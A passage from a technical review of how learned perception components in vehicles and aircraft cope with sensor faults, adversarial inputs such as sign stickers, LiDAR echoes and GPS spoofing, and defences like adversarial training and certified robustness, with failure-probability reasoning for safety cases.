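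The indicator shifts s by a fixed amount and leaves the weight on redness at 8, although redness may deserve a different weight when it is the only evidence. Training a separate model for each set of available sensors solves this problem, but n sensors have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations. Two sensors need three models and ten need 1,023, and developers have to test each one. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) describes a case where a separate model might help. A model that flags failing sensors performed poorly on one test flight because one of its input sensors was off throughout that flight but on during all the others. The researchers suggest training another model for flights without that sensor. Because there was only one such flight, they would probably have to train it on the other flights with the sensor's readings deleted, which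 assumes that the sensor's absence is unrelated to how the aircraft was flying.

The fifth remedy, input dropout, trains a single model on examples from which inputs have been removed at random. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) applies it to a system with cameras and a laser scanner. Half of the training examples contain data from both sensors, a quarter have no laser data and a quarter have blank images. The model can then learn to work with whatever remains. But random removal simulates only data missing completely at random, so a training image is as likely to be blank in sunshine as in snow.

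### Losing the cameras or the laser scanner

Many of the recent measurements come from research on self-driving cars. These cars often combine cameras with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. The tests below use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. The systems tested are object detectors, like the one for runway signs. Their usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over all object classes. It is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in each class and raises fewer false alarms.

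BEVFusion, a widely used detector, turns camera and LiDAR data into two overhead feature maps, stacks them, and uses later layers to find objects. When Zhang and colleagues removed all LiDAR points, its score fell from 66.9 to 0.0. Their addition, Grace-BEV, gives the detector a second camera path that works without LiDAR and a small network that sets how much the detector uses it. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) averages the two maps when both sensors work and passes on a single map when one is missing. It trains the same later layers on camera data alone, LiDAR data alone, and both together. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight of each sensor for every cell of the map and randomly removes inputs during training with a probability of 0.15.

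| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BEVFusion with input dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 | Essl and colleagues |
| UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | Essl and colleagues |
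| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 | Essl and colleagues |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 | Narayanan and colleagues |

The last row is calculated from Narayanan and colleagues' finding that MambaFusion keeps 85.2 per cent of its mAP after total camera loss and 67.3 per cent after total LiDAR loss. In every row, losing the LiDAR does more damage than losing the cameras, because a camera image contains no direct measurement of distance. Two research groups found that the original BEVFusion collapses, so the result is unlikely to be due to one test set-up.

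Input dropout alone raised BEVFusion's score without LiDAR to 12.1, but it lowered the score with both sensors by more than 10 points and also lowered the score without cameras. The training procedure may partly explain these results. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Grace-BEV at once, it scored only 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without LiDAR. It did much better when they trained the camera path first, then the parts that combine the sensors, and finally the whole network.

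Dropout training also protects mainly against the failures it includes. A version whose dropout training never removed LiDAR scored 5.2 without LiDAR. One whose training never removed the cameras scored 34.8 without cameras, instead of 63.6.

### How a bad stream damages a good one

To learn whether a failed sensor does more harm than having no such sensor at all, researchers have to compare the damaged system with one built without it. The percentage of accuracy that the damaged system keeps does not show this. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on cameras alone, and it scored 32.6. BEVFusion, which was built to use LiDAR as well, scored 0.0 with the same images once the LiDAR was gone.

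When one of two sensors fails, a detector that combines them can do worse than one that uses only the working sensor. Suppose a detector reports a car when the camera's evidence plus the LiDAR's evidence exceeds 3. A car contributes 2 from the camera and 4 from the LiDAR, and an empty road contributes 0 from each. With both sensors working, a car totals 6 and the detector makes no errors. If the LiDAR fails and contributes 0, every car totals 2 and the detector misses them all, because training set the threshold for the sum of both sensors. A camera-only detector with a threshold of 1 would find every car from the same camera evidence. If the LiDAR instead gets stuck at 4, the combined detector always reports a car, even when the road is empty.

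In BEVFusion the camera and LiDAR streams can also mix earlier. A camera image does not directly show how far away an object is, so one of the camera paths in Grace-BEV uses LiDAR data to place image features on the overhead map. Zhang and colleagues removed the LiDAR and forced the trained detector to use only that path, and it scored 0.0. On the same images, it scored 31.6 when forced to use only the path that works without LiDAR. It scored 32.8 with its learned mixture of the two paths, almost exactly the score of the camera-only detector. Grace-BEV therefore removes the harm caused by the missing LiDAR but cannot replace the information LiDAR supplied.

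The same thing happens when the cameras fail. In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) studied panoptic segmentation, in which a model assigns every LiDAR point to a class and, for things such as cars, to an individual object. The score for this task, panoptic quality, combines how many objects the model recognises with how accurately it outlines them. The team retrained three existing fusion models with camera dropout and compared each with its LiDAR-only version.

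| Model | LiDAR-only version | Both sensors | Fusion model after camera loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Without camera input, the three existing models scored between 4.2 and 5.0 points below their LiDAR-only versions, even though their training had included this failure. UP-Fuse lost 1.2 points. It estimates an uncertainty U between 0 and 1 for each part of the camera data and multiplies the camera features by 1 − U before combining them with the LiDAR features. It learns U by training to predict how much the features change when the image is corrupted.

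On average, fusion is still worthwhile. IAL gains 3.1 points from working cameras and loses 4.6 when they fail, so the LiDAR-only version would have the better average only if the cameras failed more than about 40 per cent of the time. But the average matters less if the losses all come on the same night. Mohan and colleagues also trained the models on daytime scenes and tested them on night scenes, in which the cameras still worked but the images were dark. The three existing models scored between 2.1 and 3.1 points below their LiDAR-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. There were only 15 night scenes, and four kinds of object did not appear in them, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the test used real recordings of a common condition, which makes it more persuasive than tests with artificially blank images.

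### Sensors that disagree about position or time

Errors can also arise when two sensors both work but the system combines their data wrongly. To match a camera pixel with a LiDAR point, the software needs to know exactly how the two sensors are mounted. Heat and vibration gradually shift the mountings, and Narayanan and colleagues cite drifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles on the road. At 50 metres, a one-degree error shifts the image by almost 0.9 metres, enough to place a pedestrian's features on the empty space alongside.

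Narayanan and colleagues simulated this error in two partial versions of MambaFusion, with and without a module that realigns the two maps. They evaluated both using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. A rotation of one degree with a shift of 10 centimetres reduced the score from 73.2 to 67.9 without the module and from 74.8 to 71.6 with it. In Mohan and colleagues' tests, a rotation of 5 degrees, well beyond the drift found in service, reduced panoptic quality by 8.3 points for IAL and 4.4 points for UP-Fuse.

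Essl and colleagues also tested misalignment in time, using MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that corrupts nuScenes data at three levels of severity. BEVFusion's detection score was 70.3 on clean data. Across the three levels, it fell to 62.8, 53.9 and 46.8 when the cameras and LiDAR were out of sync, and to 58.4, 49.4 and 42.4 when they were spatially misaligned.

These tests also show that training for total sensor loss helps little with other faults. Essl and colleagues tested five kinds of damage, namely fewer LiDAR beams, fog in the camera images, motion blur, and misalignment in position and in time. Averaged over all 15 combinations of fault and severity, BEVFusion scores 52.7 and SB-BEVFusion 53.2. After total LiDAR loss, the same design change had raised mAP from 1.1 to 20.0. SB-BEVFusion can leave out a sensor that is missing altogether, but when a sensor still delivers damaged data, the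 system averages them with the good data.

### Degraded images of runways

Tests on damaged images often use a standard set of corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich developed for ImageNet-C, an early corruption benchmark. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used five of these corruptions to test a detector that finds the runway during landing. They trained a small network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an error when the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. The table shows the percentage of images with an error.

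| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Fog | 24.2 | 26.1 | 29.3 |
| Frosted blur | 27.2 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Brightness | 28.1 | 45.1 | 60.5 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 42.1 | 61.6 |
| Random pixel noise | 31.9 | 60.0 | 81.6 |

The error rate on clean images is high partly because the criterion is strict. A predicted box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. Some of the errors are poorly fitting boxes around the right runway. The test set also included images taken outside the approach angles and distances for which the detector was designed.

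Pixel noise reduced the detector's performance far more than fog did, but this does not mean that a noisy camera is more dangerous than a foggy approach, because the levels "mild" and "strong" have no common physical scale and real fog can hide a runway completely. Fog is also outside this detector's operational design domain, which allows only clear daylight, whereas a faulty camera can produce noise or poor focus on a clear day.

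### Wrong values in flight, engine and industrial data

Most aircraft sensors produce a few numbers per second instead of images. This makes faults easier to describe, but a wrong number can look normal. In the flight-test study, the model that flags failing sensors compares each sensor with others that measure the same thing. Some of its errors came from a persistent disagreement between one sensor and its backup, which the researchers suspect had temporarily malfunctioned. Once the backup behaved normally again, the model detected the other sensor's failure almost perfectly. This is an example from real flight data of a wrong input causing model errors, although it is a single episode and its cause is unconfirmed.

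*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a larger test on simulated jet engines. A model predicts each of 14 sensor readings from the other 13 and four operating variables. If a reading is too far from its prediction, the system raises an alarm and can replace the reading with the prediction, which is a form of imputation. The replacements removed 73 to 94 per cent of the error, depending on the sample of engines, and at most 8 per cent of them increased it.

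But the system raised an alarm for only 29 to 45 per cent of the faulty readings, and for 4.5 per cent of those where the fault was smaller than half the normal scatter of the prediction error. Errors this small may be harmless, but a slow drift also begins with a small error. The study did not measure how the undetected errors would affect a classifier that used the readings.

The damage from gaps in a time series depends on how much the remaining values have in common with the missing ones. *An End-to-End Model for Time Series Classification* (2024) compared several classifiers on standard datasets with 20 to 80 per cent of the values missing. On 50words, a set of handwritten word outlines, the best accuracy was 0.81 with 20 per cent missing and 0.76 with 80 per cent missing. On Adiac, a set of outlines of microscopic algae, the best accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.74 at 60 per cent missing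 and to 0.45 at 80 per cent. A classifier that tolerates moderate gaps may therefore lose accuracy sharply when more values are missing.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested models that predict future values instead of classes. They used data on air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic, and simulated eight faults, including drift, noise, spikes, stuck sensors and missing data. Some of the models that were most accurate on clean data lost a great deal of accuracy under faults, and the ranking of the models sometimes changed.

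No single remedy was best for all faults. Training on deliberately harmful changes or on random noise helped most where wrong values caused the damage. On the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did more harm, training on other simulated faults worked best. These results concern forecasting, so the size of the losses does not carry over to classifiers. However, a developer who chooses a classifier by its accuracy on clean data faces the same risk.

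### What simulated faults leave out

A benchmark measures the error rate for a given fault, but the error rate in service also depends on how often the fault occurs. The runway detector makes errors on 41.4 per cent of images if all 15 corruptions are equally common. If 1 per cent of images have strong noise and the rest are clean, the error rate is 0.99 × 20.2 + 0.01 × 81.6 = 20.8 per cent. If 10 per cent have strong noise, it is 26.3 per cent. Windmann and colleagues chose their fault levels to make models comparable and did not estimate them from faults in the field. They advise developers to validate a model against the recorded faults of the system in which it will run.

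The simulation can change the result more than the choice of detector does. Narayanan and colleagues list a score of 62.8 for BEVFusion in snow, taken from earlier work on the nuScenes-C benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also used weather settings from nuScenes-C, but their version of BEVFusion scored 59.4 in the lightest snow and 0.5 in the heaviest, averaging 28.8. Their simulated snow affects the camera images, removes LiDAR points and adds false ones. Neither figure is a reliable guide to performance in a particular snowstorm. Runway tests have a similar weakness. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of camera-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or on images from a single simulator.

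Many tests also use faults that are easier to recognise than real ones, such as a blank image or an empty point cloud. SB-BEVFusion must be given the identity of the missing sensor so that it can leave it out. But a loose cable may deliver only every third frame, or a camera may freeze while its status flag still reports valid data. Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of partial fault by removing LiDAR points from up to three regions around objects. As the number of regions grew, BEVFusion's score fell to 62.8, 57.6 and 50.9, while Grace-BEV scored 66.7, 63.9 and 59.8. This decline is smaller than the drop after total loss, but most of the LiDAR data were still correct.

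The largest gap in the tests is faults that occur together. Windmann and colleagues simulate one fault at a time and exclude faults that trigger others. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* is an exception, because its tests can disturb all the rotation or acceleration measurements at once.

Combined faults matter because most remedies rely on something that still works. Grace-BEV falls back on the cameras when the LiDAR fails, but heavy snow affects both. At the second-highest snow level, BEVFusion scored 7.0. Grace-BEV scored 12.1, about the same as CenterPoint, an older LiDAR-only detector, which scored 11.9. At the highest level, none of the three scored above 2.5.

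The engine test is similarly limited because it contains faults in only one sensor at a time and the four operating variables are always correct. If one cause shifted several sensors' readings in the same direction, the predictions made from those readings would shift too, and the wrong readings could appear consistent with one another.

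## Adversarial inputs: errors chosen by someone

An attacker can push every feature in the most harmful direction and make two sensors give wrong readings that agree, which random faults rarely do. A draft European standard on AI security, *prEN 18282*, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". That definition is hard to test against because it includes trivial attacks that anyone can carry out, such as putting a sack over a sign to defeat a sign detector.

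### Allowed changes and a goal

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make, what outcome the attacker wants and what the attacker knows about the system. Let x be an input and Δ the set of allowed changes. An adversarial input is x + δ, where δ is a change in Δ that produces the outcome the attacker wants. That outcome may be any wrong class or a particular one, such as "no sign". Δ might contain every change that shifts each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or every change confined to a small square of the image. The attacker may have a copy of the network's weights or only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

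The same classifier then has two error rates:

average error = the probability that a random change to a random input gives a wrong answer

worst-case error = the probability that a random input has at least one change in Δ that gives a wrong answer

A draft international standard on testing neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) measures adversarial robustness in the worst case, as the misclassification rate when an attack may alter each input by up to a fixed maximum.

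The two rates can be far apart, as the invented sign classifier, s = 8r + 6c − 7, shows. A patch with r = 0.7 and c = 0.75 has s = 3.1 and a "sign" score of 0.96. If Δ allows an error of up to 0.25 in each feature and a fault causes random errors in both, with every value equally likely, the answer changes only when both features fall almost as low as they can. The probability of this is 1 in 150. An attacker with the same limits can set r to 0.45 and c to 0.5, which gives s = −0.4 and changes the answer every time. With thousands of features the gap is usually much wider, because random errors mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose errors that add up.

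### Why natural failure rates do not carry over

The failure probability of a learned component depends on how often each input occurs in service, and an attacker changes those frequencies. If the images that fool a sign detector make up one in a billion of the frames that cameras naturally record, the measured failure rate is very low, but an attacker who can reproduce one of those images can present it every time a vehicle approaches. An image that rarely occurs naturally can still be easy to find, because the attacker searches for it instead of waiting for it to appear. In the example above, an attacker who knows the two weights can read off the best direction immediately.

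Filtering over time also loses much of its value. Suppose the sign detector needs 6 detections in the last 12 frames to confirm a sign, and the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of frames, independently. The detector then fails to confirm the sign about once in 20,000 attempts. But a sticker on the sign appears in all 12 frames, so the misses it causes are not independent. Snow can also cause a run of misses, but an attacker can choose a sticker pattern that the network handles especially badly.

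Since an attack has no meaningful rate per flight hour, security engineers tend to grade how difficult it is and how severe its effects would be.

### Altered pixels, altered objects and false signals

An attacker's options depend on where the change enters the system. Someone who alters digital data, for example on the link between the camera and the computer, can set every pixel exactly. This attack is the easiest to study and the source of most published figures, but it requires access to the aircraft's electronics, and an intruder who has it could often falsify the detector's output directly. Experiments with tiny pixel changes are therefore better evidence of how fragile a network is than of what attackers will do.

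An attacker can alter an object in the scene without access to the electronics, but the change has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible, but a driver might have taken them for vandalism.

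An attacker can also send a false signal to the sensor without changing the scene. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied false laser echoes that make a LiDAR record points where there is nothing. In tests on recorded driving data, well-chosen echoes made a learned detector report a non-existent obstacle about 75 per cent of the time. The sensor and data link work normally during such an attack, so checks for broken hardware do not detect it.

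### False satellite signals in airliners

Airliners already encounter false signals on a large scale, although most of the affected equipment does not use machine learning. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the time from very weak radio signals from GPS and similar systems. A safety bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of interference. Jamming stops receivers from locking on to the satellites, which produces a missing input. Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals that make receivers compute the wrong position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once but may not notice spoofing for some time, and no specific cockpit alert identifies which is occurring.

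The official figures count different things. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade body, collects incident reports. Reported spoofing rose by 193 per cent and reported jamming by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025 (IATA, 2026). These percentages partly reflect how willing crews are to file reports. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids that problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. It lists 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. These figures include losses from any cause, so they do not measure spoofing.

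Six countries around the Baltic gave ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, counts of flights affected by interference from Russian territory. The monthly totals in ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) add up to 122,607 flights between January and April 2025. The share of flights affected in the region's airspace rose from about 7.5 per cent in May 2024 to 27.4 per cent in April 2025. Again, most of these cases may not have been spoofing. The count for one spoofing transmitter, near Rostov, was 293 flights in four months, and their reported positions moved in a circle around the city.

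*(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) attributes to EASA a total of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The figure is second-hand, since the source is the RNT Foundation's summary of an *Aviation Week* article. The foundation campaigns for backups to satellite navigation.

The false position affects every system that relies on it. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a wrong position can trigger an order to pull up over flat ground or the sea. EASA describes crews responding with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with air traffic control. Such an order also takes priority over warnings about nearby traffic. Spoofing can also falsify the position the aircraft broadcasts, disrupt its clock and leave systems unreliable after the aircraft has left the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA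 found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

The terrain warning is conventional software that does what its developers specified with a false position, so none of this requires a flaw in a trained model. Receivers can catch a single bad signal by comparing satellites with one another, but a spoofer can falsify several signals so that they agree with one another. A classifier that used position as a feature would receive the same false value.

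So far crews have coped by using radio beacons and inertial navigation, and with help from air traffic controllers. EASA does not consider the problem an unsafe condition that calls for mandatory action. But EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and finds no technical solution that could reach every aircraft type soon. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concludes that the FAA has more work to do to prevent such attacks.

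### Are physical attacks practical in flight?

Sceptics can fairly object that attacks would be harder in aviation than in the road experiments. An airliner moves fast, so any object on the ground is in view only briefly and from a changing angle. Airports have fences, the networks are not public, and two pilots are watching. Even successful interference often has little effect. LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* describes a 20-minute burst of suspected jamming over the North Sea in November 2026, after which the flights continued without operational problems.

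The objection is strong against a sticker that has to fool a camera from cruising height, but weaker on the ground. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers the sign detector's 85-metre range in about five and a half seconds, similar to a car approaching a stop sign, and airport staff already have access to the airfield. Keeping the network secret gives limited protection, because an adversarial input designed for one network often fools another that does the same task.

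The objection largely fails for false signals, since transmitters on the ground already mislead receivers in aircraft at cruising height. According to the RNT Foundation, most spoofers target military aircraft and drones, but their broadcasts also affect civil flights. This proves that someone can deliver a false input to an airliner, but an attack on a classifier needs more than that, and these signals were not designed to exploit a learned component. Airliners have so far had few safety-related classifiers to attack, so the lack of such incidents is weak evidence either way.

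### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to attack the network while training it. For each group of training examples, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each input value would affect the error. It moves every value slightly in the harmful direction, cuts back anything that exceeds the limits of Δ, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the weights to give the correct answer on the altered examples. If L is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, ordinary training minimises the average of L(f(x), y), where y is the correct class. Adversarial training minimises the average of

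max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y).

For a weighted sum, the maximum has an exact formula. If each feature of the sign classifier may be off by 0.25, a sign is safe only if s exceeds 0.25 × (8 + 6) = 3.5, so training pushes signs beyond 3.5 instead of just above zero. For a deep network, the algorithm can only search for the maximum, and it may miss the worst change. The search also makes training several times slower, because each search step requires another pass through the network.

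Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps per colour value, their ordinary network fell from 95 per cent accuracy to less than 4 per cent under attack. Their adversarially trained network scored 46 per cent under attack, but only 87 per cent on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used artificially generated training images and far more computation to reach 74 per cent under attack and 94 per cent on unaltered images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent, partly because some altered images no longer look like their original class even to people.

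Accuracy measured this way can overstate the true figure, because a better attack may find harmful changes that the first one missed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences. Seven worked largely by making the search for such changes difficult, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training has held up much better, but it protects mainly against the changes used in training.

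### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change in Δ can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a certificate, but its radius is usually tiny for deep networks. Two other methods do better.

Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Suppose a network has one input, x, and computes h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.2) and s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1, where a positive s means "sign". If x lies between 0.48 and 0.52, h₁ lies between 0.48 and 0.52 and h₂ between 0.28 and 0.32. Therefore s is at least 0.48 − 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.06, so the network answers "sign" for every x in the range.

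If x may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation gives a lowest s of 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the proof fails even though s is exactly 0.1 throughout this range, because h₁ and h₂ rise together. Simple bound propagation does not account for that connection, and its bounds get looser from layer to layer. More precise methods track some of the connections but need more computation. Developers can also add the bounds to the training loss, which makes networks easier to certify but often less accurate. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) combine such bounds with adversarial training in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*.

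Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times, with standard deviation σ in each value, and returns the class that wins most often. Let p₁ be the probability of the winning class under this noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

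R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If only p₁ is known, setting p₂ to its largest possible value, 1 − p₁, gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The proof uses the overlap between the noise distributions around the original input and the moved one. Moving the input by a distance r changes p₁ to a value no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), whatever the classifier, where Φ(x) is the share of the area to the left of x. This lower bound stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

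With σ = 0.25, a p₁ of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32 and a p₁ of 0.99 gives 0.58. Developers cannot calculate p₁ exactly for a deep network, so they must estimate it from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same class, p₁ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is about 0.95. At a millisecond per copy, classifying them takes 100 seconds, in which an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 1.5 kilometres. Developers can certify test images in advance, but those certificates do not cover the frames the camera records in service.

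In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) improved the results by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Defence | Images | Allowed change | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
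| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | 94 | 74, under attack |
| Bound propagation, De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2 steps per value | 80 | 63, certified |
| Bound propagation, De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | 53 | 35, certified |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | Total length 0.5 | 67 | 49, certified |
| Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | Total length 0.5 | 83 | 71, certified |

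For any one network, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack. ISO/IEC draws a similar distinction between formal methods, which can provide guarantees, and statistical methods, which cannot but can explore more of the input space and find counter-examples. Even the best figures here are far from an objective such as one failure in 1,000 flight hours, although the units differ and a runway-sign task is easier than one with 1,000 classes.

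### Patches, false echoes and lost sensors

The certified changes are also very small. ImageNet networks typically receive 150,528 numbers per image, each between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, the certified radius, alters each number by only 0.0013 if spread evenly, which is a third of one brightness step. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 per cent of the image, and changes each of the 7,500 numbers there by 0.5 produces a change of length 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. This is 87 times the certified radius. If the camera fails and a uniformly grey image turns black, the length is 194. Both changes are far larger than the certified radius, so the certificate, though still true, does not cover them.

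The measure of distance may be unsuitable for other sensors. A false LiDAR echo adds points where there were none, and spoofing can move a reported position by many kilometres. A proof that errors of a few centimetres do not change a classifier's output covers neither case.

Researchers can certify robustness to some larger changes if they define Δ to include them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) classifies many copies of an image with different areas masked, so that at least one mask hides the whole of an attacker's patch. It certified 62 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against any single square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch or a second patch elsewhere. No such method can certify an answer when the only sensor that saw the object is lost, because the information is gone.

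### Security assessment and failing safely

Aviation regulators handle deliberate interference through a security assessment. In Europe, the guidance is AMC 20-42 (AMC means "acceptable means of compliance"). An applicant identifies the threats that could affect safety, adds protections, and uses analysis, security-oriented robustness tests and reviews to verify that the protections work. The applicant repeats these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable.

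EASA applies this guidance to learned components in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Applicants should consider evasion, in which small changes to the input cause large changes in the output, and poisoning, in which someone alters the data to steer the model's behaviour. They should also consider "oracle" attacks, in which someone submits many inputs and studies the outputs. The attacker can use what they learn to steal the design or to help with evasion later. Applicants then document their protections against each risk and verify that the protections work.

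According to the same paper, no recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and the security of a learned component is expected to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. The paper therefore calls for systems with such components to be resilient and to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. The record of broken defences and the small certified radii both support this position.

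Aviation security guidance has gaps. The European rules behind AMC 20-42 concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which describes a tampered data link much better than a sticker on a sign. In the United States, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) criticised the machine-learning standards then in preparation for covering unintentional errors but not attacks. It also warned that existing security standards might protect the software on the aircraft but not the data and computers used to train it.

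If the sign detector fails safely by switching itself off whenever an image looks suspicious, an attacker can disable it by making images look suspicious. Losing the detector is tolerable if it only provides an alert that backs up two pilots. But if the aircraft needs a function to land, losing that function may be as dangerous as a wrong answer, so the aircraft also needs another way to perform it that the same attack does not disable.

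## Reliability: how often a learned component may be wrong

When there is no attacker, the images that reach the sign detector depend on the weather, the light and the aircraft's route. Engineers can sample these conditions and count how often each occurs, so a failure rate is meaningful even though the network is deterministic.

### How a fixed function can have a failure probability

Because a network that no longer learns is deterministic, its answer to any particular image is always right or always wrong. Pai obtains a probability by adding up how often the wrongly answered inputs occur:

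probability of failure = sum over all inputs x of e(x) × P(x)

P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose there are only four kinds of image with a sign in them, and the network responds the same way to every image of a given kind.

| Kind of image | Share at airport A | Share at airport B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
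| Clear daylight | 80% | 60% | Detects the sign |
| Overcast | 12% | 18% | Detects the sign |
| Low sun | 6% | 15% | Misses the sign |
| Heavy rain | 2% | 7% | Misses the sign |

The same network has a failure probability of 0.08 at airport A and 0.22 at airport B. The only random factor is which image it receives next.

The failure probability is closely related to what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, the average loss on new inputs from the same source. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two are equal, as Pai proves. A safety engineer can then set a target for the same quantity that a data scientist measures.

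To convert a component's error rate per answer into a failure rate per hour, engineers need to know how often it has to answer. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car's pedestrian detector that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. It would fail 0.06 times per hour in a city, with one obstacle per minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, with one obstacle per hour.

### Whether the figure belongs in a fault tree

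Safety engineers combine failure probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, their probabilities roughly add up when they are small. For example, if the detector misses a sign with probability 0.0002 and the cockpit display fails with probability 0.0001, the probability that the crew gets no alert is about 0.0003. If the event requires several failures together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

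By convention, only hardware failures have probabilities in the tree. According to EASA, the calculation accounts for software only through the reliability of its input data and of the hardware that runs it. Pai follows this convention for the ordinary software in the braking controller and the cockpit warning system, but also includes the network's wrong responses in the tree as an event with its own probability, which Pai acknowledges departs from normal practice.

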